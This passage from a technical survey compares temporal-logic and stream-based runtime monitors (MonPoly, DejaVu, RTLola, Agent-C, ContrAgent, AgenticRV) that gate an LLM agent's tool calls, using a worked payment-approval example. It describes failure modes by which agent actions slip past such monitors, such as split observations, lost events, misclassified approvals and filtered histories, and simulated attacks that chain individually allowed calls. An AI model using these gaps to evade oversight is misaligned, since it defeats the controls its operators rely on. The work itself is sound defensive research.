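pay(p,a) and not once approve(p)
```

The table lists the values that satisfy each part of it at every event of the payment trace. A dash means that no values do.

| Minute | Event | approve(p) | once approve(p) | pay(p,a) | Whole formula |
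|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(A) | A | A | – | – |
| 1 | pay(A,120) | – | A | (A,120) | – |
| 3 | approve(B) | B | A, B | – | – |
| 4 | pay(B,180) | – | A, B | (B,180) | – |
| 6 | pay(A,90) | – | A, B | (A,90) | – |
| 8 | pay(C,60) | – | A, B | (C,60) | (C,60) |
| 19 | approve(D) | D | A, B, D | – | – |
| 20 | pay(D,200) | – | A, B, D | (D,200) | – |

At minute 8 the monitor outputs the pair (C,60), which a gate can show to the user.

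The column for "once" follows the same step-by-step rule as the propositional operator, with sets in place of truth values. Havelund, Peled and Ulus, in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, write the general version for "since". "Or" becomes the union of two sets, and "and" becomes their intersection:

```text
(once F) at i     =  F at i   union   (once F) at i-1
(F since G) at i  =  G at i   union   (F at i  intersect  (F since G) at i-1)
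```

Sánchez turns "once" into a counter by replacing the "or" in its recursive definition with "+". Havelund and colleagues replace the "or" with set union, which gives the set of names seen so far. This set can grow with every new payee.

Small changes to the formula give stricter rules. If an approval lasts five minutes, the author writes `once[0,5] approve(p)`. At minute 6 the approval of A is six minutes old and the set contains only B, so the payment of $90 to A becomes a violation too. The formula `(not revoke(p)) since approve(p)` expresses the stricter rule about revoked approvals. The monitor then removes a payee from the set at a revocation and restores it at the next approval, without the author having to program either step.

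### Counting with aggregation

Quantifiers alone are a clumsy way to count, and they can't add up amounts. Aggregation, which David Basin and colleagues added to MFOTL in 2015, computes a number from the values that satisfy a formula. Kekatos and colleagues use MonPoly's counting operator for the rule that an agent may operate a device at most twice in six hours. A violation is:

```text
(c <- CNT s; d (ONCE[0,6] actuate(d,s))) AND c >= 3
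```

In this formula, *d* is a device and *s* is a number that distinguishes its actions. The inner formula collects the actions of the last six hours as pairs of *d* and *s*. The operator `CNT s; d` groups these pairs by device and sets *c* to the number of values of *s* in each group. In the test log, the agent operates device 7 at hours 0, 2 and 5. At hour 5 the inner formula has the solutions (7,1), (7,2) and (7,3), so *c* is 3 and MonPoly reports a violation. MonPoly reports no violation for the later actions at hours 30, 33 and 40, because no six-hour window contains all three.

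The count depends on the number *s* because the solutions of a formula form a set, which contains each pair only once. If all three actions had carried the same *s*, the count would be 1. Likewise, two payments of $90 to A within one window would count as one unless each event also carried its own call number.

The formula needs a further correction before a gate can use it, because it stays true at every event while three actions remain in the window. If the agent reads a sensor at hour 6, when the three actions are still in the window, MonPoly would report another violation. In a log this is a duplicate, but a gate would block the sensor reading. Adding `AND (EXISTS s. actuate(d,s))` restricts the rule to events at which the agent operates the device.

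### Finite tables in MonPoly

MonPoly represents the solutions of each subformula as a finite table with one column per variable, and it evaluates logical operators as database operations. For "and", it joins two tables, keeping the combinations of rows that agree on shared variables. For "or", it merges tables with the same columns, and for "exists", it drops the quantified variable's column.

At minute 8 of the payment trace, the work goes as follows:

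1. The event pay(C,60) gives a table for `pay(p,a)` with the single row (C,60). The table for `approve(p)` is empty.
2. MonPoly merges the empty table into the stored one for `once approve(p)`, which still contains A and B.
3. It takes the payment table and removes every row whose payee is in the stored table. C is not there, so the row stays.
4. It reports (C,60) with the time of the event.

In the third step, MonPoly never computes `not once approve(p)` by itself. That formula has infinitely many solutions, namely every possible name except A and B, and no finite table can represent them. Combined with `pay(p,a)`, the negation only removes rows from a table that is already finite. MonPoly therefore accepts some formulas and rejects others that look just as harmless:

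| Formula | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `pay(p,a) and not once approve(p)` | yes | removes rows from the payment table |
| `not once approve(p)` | no | nearly every name is a solution |
| `pay(p,a) and a > 200` | yes | filters the payment table |
| `a > 200` | no | infinitely many amounts are solutions |
| `approve(p) or pay(q,a)` | no | after approve(A), any *q* and *a* are solutions |
| `pay(p,a) implies once approve(p)` | no | a name that received no payment is a solution |

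The last row is the approval rule without its quantifiers. This is why Kekatos and colleagues give MonPoly the violation form of each rule. Formulas whose tables are guaranteed to be finite are called "safe-range", and MonPoly can check whether a formula is safe-range before monitoring starts. This check makes rules harder to write, because authors have to understand why a rule with a clear meaning fails it. They can often repair the rule by adding the event it concerns, as in the first and third rows.

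Time bounds require some extra storage. For `once[0,5] approve(p)`, the monitor must also store the time of the latest approval of each payee, so that it can drop the payee after five minutes.

The tables are fast enough for agents. On a STAC log with 357 time points, MonPoly processed between 52,000 and 179,000 events a second and used 8 to 14 megabytes of memory. It was faster on longer logs, because starting the program takes up much of the time on short ones. These measurements were made on finished logs, so they leave out the time a harness would need to pass a pending call to MonPoly and wait for the answer.

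### Binary decision diagrams in DejaVu

MonPoly restricts negation because of the tables it uses, though the logic itself doesn't require this. Havelund and colleagues note that another version of MonPoly represents sets with regular expressions, which can describe infinite sets and allow negation anywhere. Their own monitor, DejaVu, also allows negation anywhere because it uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs). Their introductory example, that a program may close a file only if it opened the file before, has the same form as the approval rule.

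DejaVu numbers the values in the order in which they first appear and writes each number in binary. With three bits, the payees of the payment trace get these codes:

```text
A = 000     B = 001     C = 010     D = 011     100 to 111 = unused
```

A set of payees then becomes a function that takes three bits and returns 1 for members of the set and 0 for everything else. For the approved payees at minute 8, A and B, the function returns 1 exactly when the first two bits are both 0, regardless of the third.

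A BDD is a compact diagram of such a function. It starts as a tree that branches on one bit at a time and ends in leaves marked 0 or 1. DejaVu then merges identical branches and deletes every test whose outcome doesn't matter, such as the test of the third bit here. This leaves two of the full tree's seven tests.

To negate a set, DejaVu swaps the leaves 0 and 1. The function for "not approved" returns 1 for C, for D, and for the four unused codes. At minute 8, D hasn't appeared in the trace yet, but the function already returns 1 for D's code. The monitor has in effect computed an infinite set, "everyone except A and B", by reserving codes for names that might still appear. The user has to choose enough bits in advance or let the diagram grow. Spare bits add little to the diagram's size, because it mostly leaves them out.

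Union and intersection become "or" and "and" on diagrams, so DejaVu can use the two update rules above almost as written. It stores diagrams only for the current and previous events. In the worst case, the size of a diagram for several variables grows with the product of the number of values each variable takes, but it is usually much smaller. Havelund and colleagues report that DejaVu is substantially faster than related tools.

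The numbering is a drawback for quantitative rules because a code reflects when a value first appeared, not its size. If the amounts 120, 180 and 90 arrive in that order, 90 gets the highest code. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that MonPoly can compare data arithmetically and handle elapsed time, while the version of DejaVu in their paper can't. DejaVu's logic also lacks aggregation. With these limits, it can express only one of the four payment rules, the approval rule. Kekatos and colleagues mention a timed extension, which would add time windows but not sums.

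### What VeriMon's proof covers

VeriMon applies Bartocci and colleagues' idea of verifying the generator, instead of each monitor, to the core of MonPoly. It is an alternative kernel, the part that evaluates formulas, and users select it with a command-line option. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked every step of the proof that VeriMon's algorithm is correct, so for any formula VeriMon accepts, the solutions it computes are the ones that the operators' definitions require.

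Kekatos and colleagues also tested MonPoly's ordinary kernel on 1,400 traces they generated for seven policies. It gave the expected verdict every time, including just inside and just outside the time windows. A proof, however, covers all traces, not just the 1,400 tested. They ran VeriMon only on an untimed rule, and they describe VeriMon's scope inconsistently. In one passage they group it with DejaVu as a tool for untimed rules, and in another they give it the same range as MonPoly.

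The proof does not cover whether the log is right, and even with a reusable engine, somebody still has to write the code that turns tool calls into predicates. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by searching for fragments in their names, and one of the fragments that marked an approval was "ack", for "acknowledge". It also matched `invite_user_to_slack`. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 595 of these calls counted as approvals, and each one stopped the rules from firing for the rest of its run. A verified monitor would have computed the correct verdict for that incorrect log. The researchers found and corrected the mistake, but it weakens their objection to application-specific code, because the logic confines that code to one place without making it less prone to error.

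### What the logics in agent systems can count

Agent systems have mostly adopted smaller logics than MFOTL, and they get their numbers from outside the logic.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, a gate with five basic constructs: Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists. The approval rule is a typical use:

```text
Before(pay(payee = p1), True, approve(payee = p2), p1 == p2)
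```

Whenever the agent calls `pay`, it must have called `approve` earlier with the same payee. The second argument could limit the rule to certain payments, and `True` applies it to all. Agent-C translates the rule and the trace into first-order logic. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas with arithmetic and other data have a solution, then checks whether the trace, including the new call, can still be extended to satisfy the rule. If it can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. Agent-C can go back to an earlier point within the call with open-weight models, but has to ask hosted models again.

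None of the five constructs can count events. Negating `Seq` for two payments would forbid a second payment, but no operator expresses "at most three" or a sum. If a tool's developer supplies a function that reads the tool's records, a rule can compare a call with those records, so a spending total could come from the payment system. Events are ordered but have no clock times.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. Compliance with the policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows almost directly from the design, because a call runs only after the solver accepts it. The agents also completed more tasks within the policies, which is a more informative result. That rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

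*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) combines future-time operators such as "eventually" with quantifiers over finite lists taken from the trace, such as all files the agent has read. It also has a counting predicate. For example, `CalledN(pay, 3, ≤)` means that the agent calls `pay` at most three times in the whole run. The predicate takes the tool's name but not the call's arguments, so it can't count the payments to each payee separately. To do that, or to sum amounts, the rule's author has to supply a function in ordinary code, which AgentLTL allows. Elkoussy and Perez exclude rules about timing and resource consumption from their current set of constraints.

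A temporal formula has a fixed meaning only if the predicates it is built from do, as a problem in AgentLTL's definitions shows. The paper presents "always (search implies eventually cite)" as the rule that a citation follows every search. But its appendix evaluates predicates such as "the agent called `cite`" over the whole trace, regardless of position, so a citation before the search would also satisfy the rule. This doesn't affect the benchmark's results, because the benchmark expresses order with separate predicates such as `Before`.

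In the main experiment, seven models carried out artificial procedures of up to 50 tool calls, with 360 runs per model and setting. One gate blocked a violating call with a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it. This gate raised the compliance scores of five models. The score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, rose from 0.60 to 0.87. A stricter gate, which ended the run after repeated violations, was the worst of the three settings for four models, because they could no longer recover from a mistake.

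Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, keep the numbers in counters beside the formula. A contract in their system, ContrAgent, consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent, both in temporal logic over finite traces. The limit "at most two transfers" is a guarantee:

```text
always (Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2)
```

Before each call, ordinary code updates the counter and compares it with 2, and the temporal formula receives only the resulting true or false. If ContrAgent rejects the call, it undoes the update, so a blocked attempt doesn't count toward the limit. The published predicates cover the number of calls to a tool, the length of an unbroken series of such calls, and the tokens consumed. They can also test the amount in the current call, but none keeps a running total of amounts. The logic also has no variables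 for data. A rule can compare an argument with a fixed set or a remembered value, but it can't quantify over all the payees that the trace might contain. The software provides the time since an earlier event, but the formal definition doesn't include it.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ContrAgent as the gate, the agent correctly refrained from forbidden tasks in 98% of cases, compared with 32% without a gate, and completed 90% of permitted tasks, compared with 91%. With a second language model as the gate, the agent was equally safe but completed only 24% of permitted tasks. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's software, so an independent test would be useful.

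Maris, which Cui, Li and colleagues published in 2025, is the exception to the pattern of smaller logics. According to Kekatos and colleagues, it expresses privacy policies for groups of agents in MFOTL and calls MonPoly while the agents run. Its rules can therefore use quantifiers, time bounds and aggregation, although privacy policies may not need to count anything. The evaluation covered only three applications, which the researchers wrote themselves, with 20 artificial queries for each.

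| System | Variables for data | Counting calls | Summing amounts | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | yes | no operator | only from a tool's own records | no |
| AgentLTL | over finite lists from the trace | per tool, over the whole run | only with the author's own function | outside the current constraints |
| ContrAgent | no | per tool, with a counter | no predicate for it | in the software only |
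| Maris | yes, through MFOTL | available through MonPoly | available through MonPoly | yes |

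## The case for using both

Kekatos and colleagues wrote their agent policies in temporal logic, but they call the stream tools RTLola and TeSSLa complementary to MonPoly for rules about quantities. On this view, an engineer can use a stream language to add up money and temporal logic to match names.

Engineers combine the two styles in several ways. They can do the arithmetic first, add the results to the events, and then evaluate the temporal formula on those events. They can run separate monitors on the same trace and merge the verdicts. They can also translate the formulas into stream equations and run everything on one engine.

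### Arithmetic first, logic second

DejaVu lacks arithmetic, so *TP-DejaVu* (Havelund, Katsaros and colleagues, 2024) adds a phase before it. This first phase reads the incoming events, does arithmetic and comparisons on the most recent ones, and sends modified events to DejaVu, the second phase. The design aims to keep the work at each event small, because a more expressive language usually requires more computation for every update.

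A stricter approval rule shows how the phases cooperate. Suppose that all approvals lapse once the session has spent more than $400, and that later payments need new ones. The first phase keeps a running sum and labels each event with a stage. In plain notation (TP-DejaVu has its own syntax):

```text
spent = 0
on approve(p):   send approve(p, stage)
on pay(p, a):    send pay(p, stage), then add a to spent
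stage is "early" while spent <= 400, and "late" afterwards
```

The second phase checks one formula:

```text
always, for all p and s:   pay(p,s) implies once approve(p,s)
```

| Minute | Event | Spent before | Event sent to the logic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(A) | 0 | approve(A, early) | – |
| 1 | pay(A,120) | 0 | pay(A, early) | holds |
| 3 | approve(B) | 120 | approve(B, early) | – |
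| 4 | pay(B,180) | 120 | pay(B, early) | holds |
| 6 | pay(A,90) | 300 | pay(A, early) | holds |
| 8 | pay(C,60) | 390 | pay(C, early) | violated |
| 19 | approve(D) | 450 | approve(D, late) | – |
| 20 | pay(D,200) | 450 | pay(D, late) | holds |

If the agent now paid A another $10, the temporal logic monitor would receive pay(A, late), find only approve(A, early), and report a violation. The formula contains no arithmetic and only tests whether two stages are equal, which DejaVu can do.

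The drawback is that nobody can read the whole rule in one place. The first phase labels a payment before adding its amount. If it added the amount first, the payment that crosses the $400 line would itself need a new approval, so the policy would change even though the formula stayed the same.

The first phase could just as well be a stream equation. With *total* as the running sum of all payments, the label is:

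```text
stage  :=  if total[-1, 0] <= 400 then early else late
```

A later package, *PyDejaVu-RV*, published by moraneus, wraps the original DejaVu program and lets authors write the first phase in Python instead. They can then compute anything Python can, but they lose guarantees such as a memory bound calculated before the run.

*Hierarchical Security Monitoring for Edge-IoT* (Kekatos et al., 2026) combines the stream language TeSSLa with MonPoly. TeSSLa runs close to each networked device and sends one truth value per time window to a gateway, where MonPoly relates the values from different devices. The combination caught coordinated attacks that no single-tier monitor in the comparison could express. This is close to the division of labour that the third view proposes. But one of its main benefits is reduced bandwidth, since the truth values take up about a ten-thousandth of the space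 of the raw packets. An agent that makes a few tool calls a minute through one harness doesn't need that reduction.

### MonPoly and RTLola on the same events

Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Hierarchical Runtime Verification for Edge-IoT Security*, ran MonPoly and RTLola side by side. Their setup emulated 15 devices, 10 of them attackers. Python programs classified each message, counted events over short windows and sent the results to a central server, which checked four rules with MonPoly and one with RTLola.

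MonPoly does the counting, though one would expect RTLola to do it. One MonPoly rule reports a coordinated attack when at least three devices raise an alert for oversized messages within 30 seconds. Another reports a persistent threat when one device raises five such alerts within an hour. RTLola's only rule checks for silence by requiring the device to send a normal message within five seconds of an alert for oversized messages.

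The rules are divided this way because the two engines track time differently. MFOTL can express the silence rule, but MonPoly advances its clock only when an event arrives. If every device stops sending events, only RTLola reports the missed deadline.

In a ten-minute run, the MonPoly rules produced 107 incidents and the RTLola rule produced 30, and all 137 identified attacking devices. Kekatos and colleagues say that no setup with MonPoly alone could make those 30 detections within a bounded delay. That would be true if the whole fleet were silent, but the server received about eleven records a second, and each would have moved MonPoly's clock forward. A MonPoly version of the silence rule would probably have caught the same cases almost as quickly, but the researchers didn't run one. Also, 20 of the 30 incidents came from a single device that normally waited four to ten seconds between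 messages, so a five-second pause was normal for it.

A single agent is more like the silent fleet, because its trace stops when it hangs. A monitor that should alert someone to an overdue receipt therefore needs its own clock. A payment gate doesn't need one, because the agent can break the four payment rules only by paying. The best reason for running RTLola beside MonPoly therefore doesn't apply to these rules.

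### Place, order and content

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) divided the work differently in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. One of their simulated agents plans medical evacuations. It requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and changes the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition. The aircraft then crosses the line. Each call is allowed on its own, but together they misuse the marking.

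To catch this, the system has one monitor for places, one for order and timing, and one for the content of texts. Each returns "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" or "violated", where "presumably" marks a judgement based on a heuristic. The system takes the worst of the three verdicts, and a setting determines whether "presumably violated" is enough to block a call.

Some rules apply only under a condition that another monitor has to check. Crossing the front line is generally lawful, so the spatial monitor can't report every crossing as a violation. Instead, it supplies a guard, the condition under which the cargo rule applies, and the other two monitors then check whether the flight breaks that rule. A plain vote among the three monitors couldn't express this dependence.

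Kekatos and colleagues give a mathematical argument for keeping the spatial rules out of the logic. One rule says that a casualty record must never be able to reach a forbidden computer system. Whether it can depends on chains of open data channels, which may have any length. No single first-order formula expresses reachability for networks of every size, and MFOTL's temporal operators don't help because they range over time, not channels. The researchers grant that if a network has a known maximum size, a rule's author can write out all the possible chains.

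This argument doesn't separate numbers from relations, since reachability is a relation. To show that the logic can't handle distances either, the paper cites DejaVu's lack of magnitude comparisons, but the engine it used was MonPoly, which supports such comparisons.

In each of the two military scenarios, all nine attacks succeeded without protection. With all three monitors and the stricter blocking setting, no attacks succeeded, and the system refused none of the nine harmless runs. Each monitor alone, and each pair, still let a substantial share of attacks through. But only the rules about order and timing ran on an established engine. The researchers wrote the spatial rules for a stream engine such as TeSSLa but checked them with their own code, and the text monitor was a fixed list of words and phrases. The experiment is good evidence for checking several kinds of information, but it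 doesn't test whether a stream language adds anything to a temporal logic.

### AgenticRV: a temporal monitor and hand-written code

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, built a general framework for such combinations, called AgenticRV. It handles a tool call in four steps:

1. An adapter for the agent's software turns the call into an event in a common format and holds the call.
2. For each monitor, AgenticRV selects the fields that the monitor may see and converts them into the input it expects, such as truth values for a temporal formula.
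3. Each monitor returns a verdict in its own vocabulary, and AgenticRV translates it into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error".
4. A policy combines the verdicts, and the adapter releases or blocks the call.

AgenticRV also records attempts separately from effects, so a blocked call doesn't count as something the agent did.

Ferrando tested it on a workflow that repairs a computer system and sends reports. The temporal monitor, Reelay, allowed a repair only if there had been an approval in the last six steps and a saved checkpoint in the last three. It also rejected any report that the application had marked as secret. The other monitor was hand-written code that compared the report's destination with a list and searched the text for a particular key marker. The test used seven scripted sequences containing 34 decisions on tool calls, six of them about unsafe requests.

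| Unsafe request | Reelay | Hand-written monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Repair without approval | blocks | allows |
| Repair with an outdated approval | blocks | allows |
| Report to an unlisted destination | allows | blocks |
| Secret report (in two sequences) | blocks | blocks |
| Secret report that the application failed to mark | allows | blocks |

All six unsafe requests ran with no monitor, two ran with either monitor alone, and none ran with both. No configuration blocked a safe request.

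These numbers follow from the setup, because Ferrando gave Reelay no destinations and the other monitor no history. Each had to miss the cases that depended on the data it lacked. A script chose the actions, so the test doesn't measure how often a real agent would attempt them. Neither monitor used a stream language, so the result can't support pairing a stream language with a temporal logic. An MFOTL rule could also have covered the destination check if the event had included the destination and the monitor had been given the list.

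### The code between two monitors

With two languages, whoever reviews a policy has to understand both and the code that connects them. In Ferrando's test, Reelay's rule is a single formula, but the function that prepares its input takes 57 lines, with a 15-line helper, and the wrapper around Reelay takes another 76. Running time is a smaller concern, since two monitors that answered immediately added about a third of a millisecond to a tool call.

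Ferrando states what the connecting code must preserve. If two histories look the same to a monitor, the correct answer must be the same for both. With *obs* for what the monitor receives and *b* for the correct answer, any two possible histories *t1* and *t2* must satisfy:

```text
obs(t1) = obs(t2)   implies   b(t1) = b(t2)
```

He also tested what happens when this fails, using a rule that a report about an incident needs an approval for the same incident. When he removed the incident's identifier from the monitor's input, the monitor could not distinguish an approval for incident A from one for incident B, and one of six unsafe reports went out. When he left the identifiers in but hid the approval events, the gate blocked both legitimate reports.

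Filtering can also change how old an approval appears, because Reelay measures age in the steps it receives. If an engineer filters out diagnostic steps to save work, an approval that was eight steps old may appear to be only five, and the repair goes through. Kekatos and colleagues warn of the reverse problem in their evacuation study. One tool call can make several facts true at once, and if the connecting code sends them as separate steps, every window measured in steps is wrong. No error message appears in either case.

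In the test with MonPoly and RTLola, Kekatos and colleagues also report that 72 of 6,872 messages were lost before reaching any monitor, because a program had read half-written lines from a shared log. RTLola used the times when events arrived instead of when they happened, so delays in the pipeline shifted its five-second window. In a payment system, one lost event would leave the session total too low for the rest of the run. If two clocks differed, a payment could also fall within the last ten minutes on one clock but not on the other. The researchers propose a message system with delivery guarantees, which would be one more component to maintain.

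### Translating the logic into streams

A translation removes much of this boundary. The author writes a formula, a compiler turns it into stream equations, and one engine evaluates these together with the numeric rules. Each part of the formula becomes a stream. Take the earlier rule about revoked approvals:

```text
always (payA implies ((not revokeA) since approveA))
```

The translation works from the inside out:

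```text
s1  :=  not revokeA
s2  :=  approveA or (s1 and s2[-1, false])
s3  :=  (not payA) or s2
trigger not s3
```

Numeric rules can now use the intermediate results. For example, *s2* is true whenever A has a valid approval. If *amountA* is the amount paid to A at an event, and zero otherwise, this equation adds up the money that A received under a valid approval:

```text
covered  :=  covered[-1, 0] + (if s2 then amountA else 0)
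```

Two separate monitors could do this only if the logic monitor sent the value of *s2* to the stream monitor at every event.

Torfah uses the same scheme to encode signal temporal logic in RTLola. He gives rules for measurements, "not", "or" and the timed "until", and an author can translate any formula of the logic by applying them repeatedly. For a timed operator, the monitor keeps one copy of the stream for each starting time.

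A compiler should do this work because it is easy to get wrong by hand, and the published encoding contains an error. A copy that starts at time *t* should close at *t + b*, where *b* is the end of the allowed interval. But the encoding's closing condition compares the clock with *b* alone, which is correct only for a copy that starts at time zero.

NASA has automated a similar process. Its tool FRET turns requirements in restricted English into temporal logic, and a second tool, Ogma, turns that into monitors in Copilot, a stream language that generates C code. Engineers can then write a requirement in one notation and run it in another without maintaining both versions by hand.

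Torfah's translation covers a logic for numerical signals, which has no variables for names, and the example above mentions only payee A. To cover every payee, a compiler would need a copy of the three streams for each name that appears. Torfah notes that his memory bounds apply to each copy and that the number of copies depends on the application. Kekatos and colleagues judge RTLola less convenient than MonPoly for rules that match data across devices, which is one reason they kept both engines.

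### The payee cap does not divide

The payee cap depends on amounts and names together. Suppose that one monitor sees only the amounts, another sees only the names, and the gate blocks a payment when either objects. Neither monitor may block harmless runs. Then:

- Payments of $120 and $90 are allowed if they go to A and B, so the first monitor has to accept the amounts 120 and 90.
- Two payments to A are allowed if they are $10 each, so the second monitor has to accept the names A and A.
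- When the agent pays A $120 and then $90, the first monitor sees 120 and 90, and the second sees A and A. Both accept, although A has received $210.

Better languages can't fix this, because the failure depends only on what each monitor observes. Similarly, Kekatos and colleagues prove that monitors that each observe a single device can't decide whether two different devices raised alerts within 30 seconds of each other.

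Doing the arithmetic first, as TP-DejaVu does, avoids the problem only by moving the whole rule into the first phase. That phase can keep a total for each payee and mark each payment as "within" or "over" the cap. But then it has already matched the names, so the formula only has to check that no payment is marked "over".

MonPoly can handle the cap without help. The rule has the same form as the limit on device operations, with a sum in place of the count and a call number *k* on each payment:

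```text
(s <- SUM a; p (ONCE pay(p,a,k))) AND s > 200
                                  AND (EXISTS b, j. pay(p,b,j))
```

At minute 6 the payments to A are (A,120,1) and (A,90,3), so *s* is 210 and MonPoly reports a violation. RTLola can also check the cap alone, by keeping a separate running total for each payee.

An author who already uses MonPoly for the approval rule or RTLola for the session budget can therefore write the cap in the same language. For this rule, a second language would add connecting code without reducing the work done in the first.

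## Tracking arguments from one call to another

Kekatos and colleagues claim that stream tools are weaker than MonPoly at "first-order joins over unbounded domains". A join combines facts from different events that share a value, such as an approval and a payment with the same payee. The domain is unbounded if nobody can list the possible values in advance, which is usually true of payee names. They make the claim within a single sentence on the choice of engine, and the papers they cite for TeSSLa and RTLola are from 2018 and 2019.

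*Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams*, by Baumeister and colleagues, describes how RTLola handles unbounded data. A specification defines a stream once, and the monitor keeps a separate copy of it, called an instance, for each value of a key. In the paper's example, a drone tracks its distance to every nearby aircraft, with no limit on how many appear. For an agent that pays invoices, the key would be the payee.

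### Spawn, eval and close

The definition of a parameterized stream has three clauses, which control the life of its instances:

- **spawn** determines when the monitor creates an instance, and for which key.
- **eval** determines when an instance gets a new value, and how the monitor computes it.
- **close** determines when the monitor deletes the instance.

In each clause, an optional condition follows the word `when`. The word `with` introduces the key in the spawn clause and the value in the eval clause. The approval rule then looks like this:

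```text
input approve: String
input pay: String

output approved(p)
  spawn with approve
  eval when p = approve with true

trigger @pay !approved(pay).hold(or: false) "Payee not approved"
```

When approve(A) arrives, the monitor creates the instance `approved(A)` and sets it to true. When B is approved at minute 3, the monitor creates a second instance and does not change the first, because the condition `p = approve` is false for A. According to the tutorial by Baumeister and colleagues, the monitor does not spawn an instance that already exists, so a second approval of A would not create another one.

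The join happens in the last line. At each payment, `approved(pay)` refers to the instance whose key is that payment's payee. When the agent pays C at minute 8, no such instance exists, so `hold` returns the default, false, and the trigger fires.

This version has no close clause, so every instance lasts until the run ends. If users can revoke approvals, the author adds an input `revoke` and one more line to the definition of `approved`:

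```text
  close when p = revoke
```

The monitor now deletes the instance when approval is revoked and creates a new one at the next approval. This is the stream version of the formula `(not revoke(p)) since approve(p)`.

The payee cap needs a number in each instance instead of a truth value. The input `amount` arrives together with `pay`:

```text
input amount: Int

output paid(p)
  spawn with pay
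  eval when p = pay with paid(p).offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + amount

trigger @pay paid(pay).hold(or: 0) > 200 "Payee cap exceeded"
```

This equation is the same as the one for the session total, except for the key. The offset refers to the previous value of the same instance, however many other payments came in between. At minute 6, the previous value of `paid(A)` is therefore 120, even though the agent paid B $180 at minute 4.

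On the payment trace, the two streams have these instances:

| Minute | Event | Instances of `approved` | Instances of `paid`, with values | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(A) | A | – | – |
| 1 | pay(A,120) | A | A: 120 | – |
| 3 | approve(B) | A, B | A: 120 | – |
| 4 | pay(B,180) | A, B | A: 120, B: 180 | – |
| 6 | pay(A,90) | A, B | A: 210, B: 180 | payee cap |
| 8 | pay(C,60) | A, B | A: 210, B: 180, C: 60 | approval |
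| 19 | approve(D) | A, B, D | A: 210, B: 180, C: 60 | – |
| 20 | pay(D,200) | A, B, D | A: 210, B: 180, C: 60, D: 200 | – |

The instances of `approved` are exactly the names in MonPoly's table for `once approve(p)` at the same minutes. So for the approval rule, the two tools store the same information and compare it with the payment in the same way.

Closing an instance deletes its history, which is harmless for approvals but can be a mistake for sums. Suppose an author closes `paid(p)` at a revocation to save memory. If a user revokes A's approval and later renews it, the total for A restarts at zero, and the agent can pay A another $200 in the same session.

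The same problem can occur when an instance starts late. Suppose the payee cap should apply only once the session has spent more than $400, and the author makes this a condition for spawning the instance. The session total passes $400 at minute 8. If the agent later pays A another $10, the monitor creates `paid(A)` with a total of 10, although A has already received $210. The author can avoid this by spawning the instance at the first payment and putting the $400 condition in the trigger. Baumeister and colleagues also mention an extension of parameterized streams, developed for other stream languages, that gives access to the complete history.

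### A map inside one stream

An author can also keep all the payees in a single stream whose value is a map, a table that assigns a value to each key. HLola supports this because its streams can carry any data type defined in Haskell, and TeSSLa has maps and sets too. In Lola's notation, with *pay* true at payments and `add` as a function that increases one entry of a map, the payee cap becomes:

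```text
totals  :=  if pay then add(totals[-1, empty], payee, amount)
                   else totals[-1, empty]
trigger pay and lookup(totals, payee) > 200
```

At minute 8, the value of `totals` is a map with the entries A: 210, B: 180 and C: 60. The language needs no new construct for this, and the author can apply any available function to the whole map, such as one that finds the payee who has received the most.

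But Baumeister and colleagues object that the rule's author has to manage the memory by hand, and they warn that a monitor can fail while it runs if the author reads an entry that isn't there. The equation above is safe because it adds the payee's entry before the trigger reads it. A map of approval times, which an author might use to let approvals expire, is riskier. It has no entry for C at minute 8, so a lookup without a default would crash the monitor at the payment it should report. With parameterized streams, `hold` requires a default, so the author has to decide in advance what a missing instance means.

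Maps can also be slow. Each value of a stream is separate from the one before it, so a simple implementation copies the whole map to change one entry. A TeSSLa compiler can change the map in place if it can prove that no other computation still uses the old version. For an agent with a few hundred payees, either method is fast enough.

### Approvals in a database

Both versions work only if the approvals are in the trace. If they are in an accounting database instead, the monitor can use the external data queries that Finkbeiner, Scheerer and colleagues added to RTLola. At the payment to C, it would query the database to check whether C is an approved payee, so it wouldn't need a stream of approvals.

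A query changes the meaning of the rule, though. The formula `once approve(p)` checks what happened earlier in the run, while a query returns what the database contains now. If an accountant approves C by telephone at minute 7, the query will find the approval but the formula will not detect it. The query will also reflect a deletion that never appeared in the trace. This is usually an advantage for a payment gate, but an auditor who replays the log a month later may get a different verdict because the database has changed.

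The harness can prevent this by recording each answer in the payment event. MonPoly can then use the answer too. If the fact `listed(p)` means that the database listed the payee at the time of the payment, the violation is `pay(p,a) and not listed(p)`. External data is therefore only a weak reason to prefer RTLola, which has the query built in, while a MonPoly user has to program it in the harness.

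### The same two rules in MFOTL

As a reminder, these are the violations of the approval rule and of the payee cap in MFOTL:

```text
pay(p,a) and not once approve(p)

(s <- SUM a; p (ONCE pay(p,a,k))) AND s > 200
                                  AND (EXISTS b, j. pay(p,b,j))
```

The variable *p* has the same function here as the parameter of the streams. The last part of the second formula picks out the payee of the current payment, as the lookup `paid(pay)` does in the stream version.

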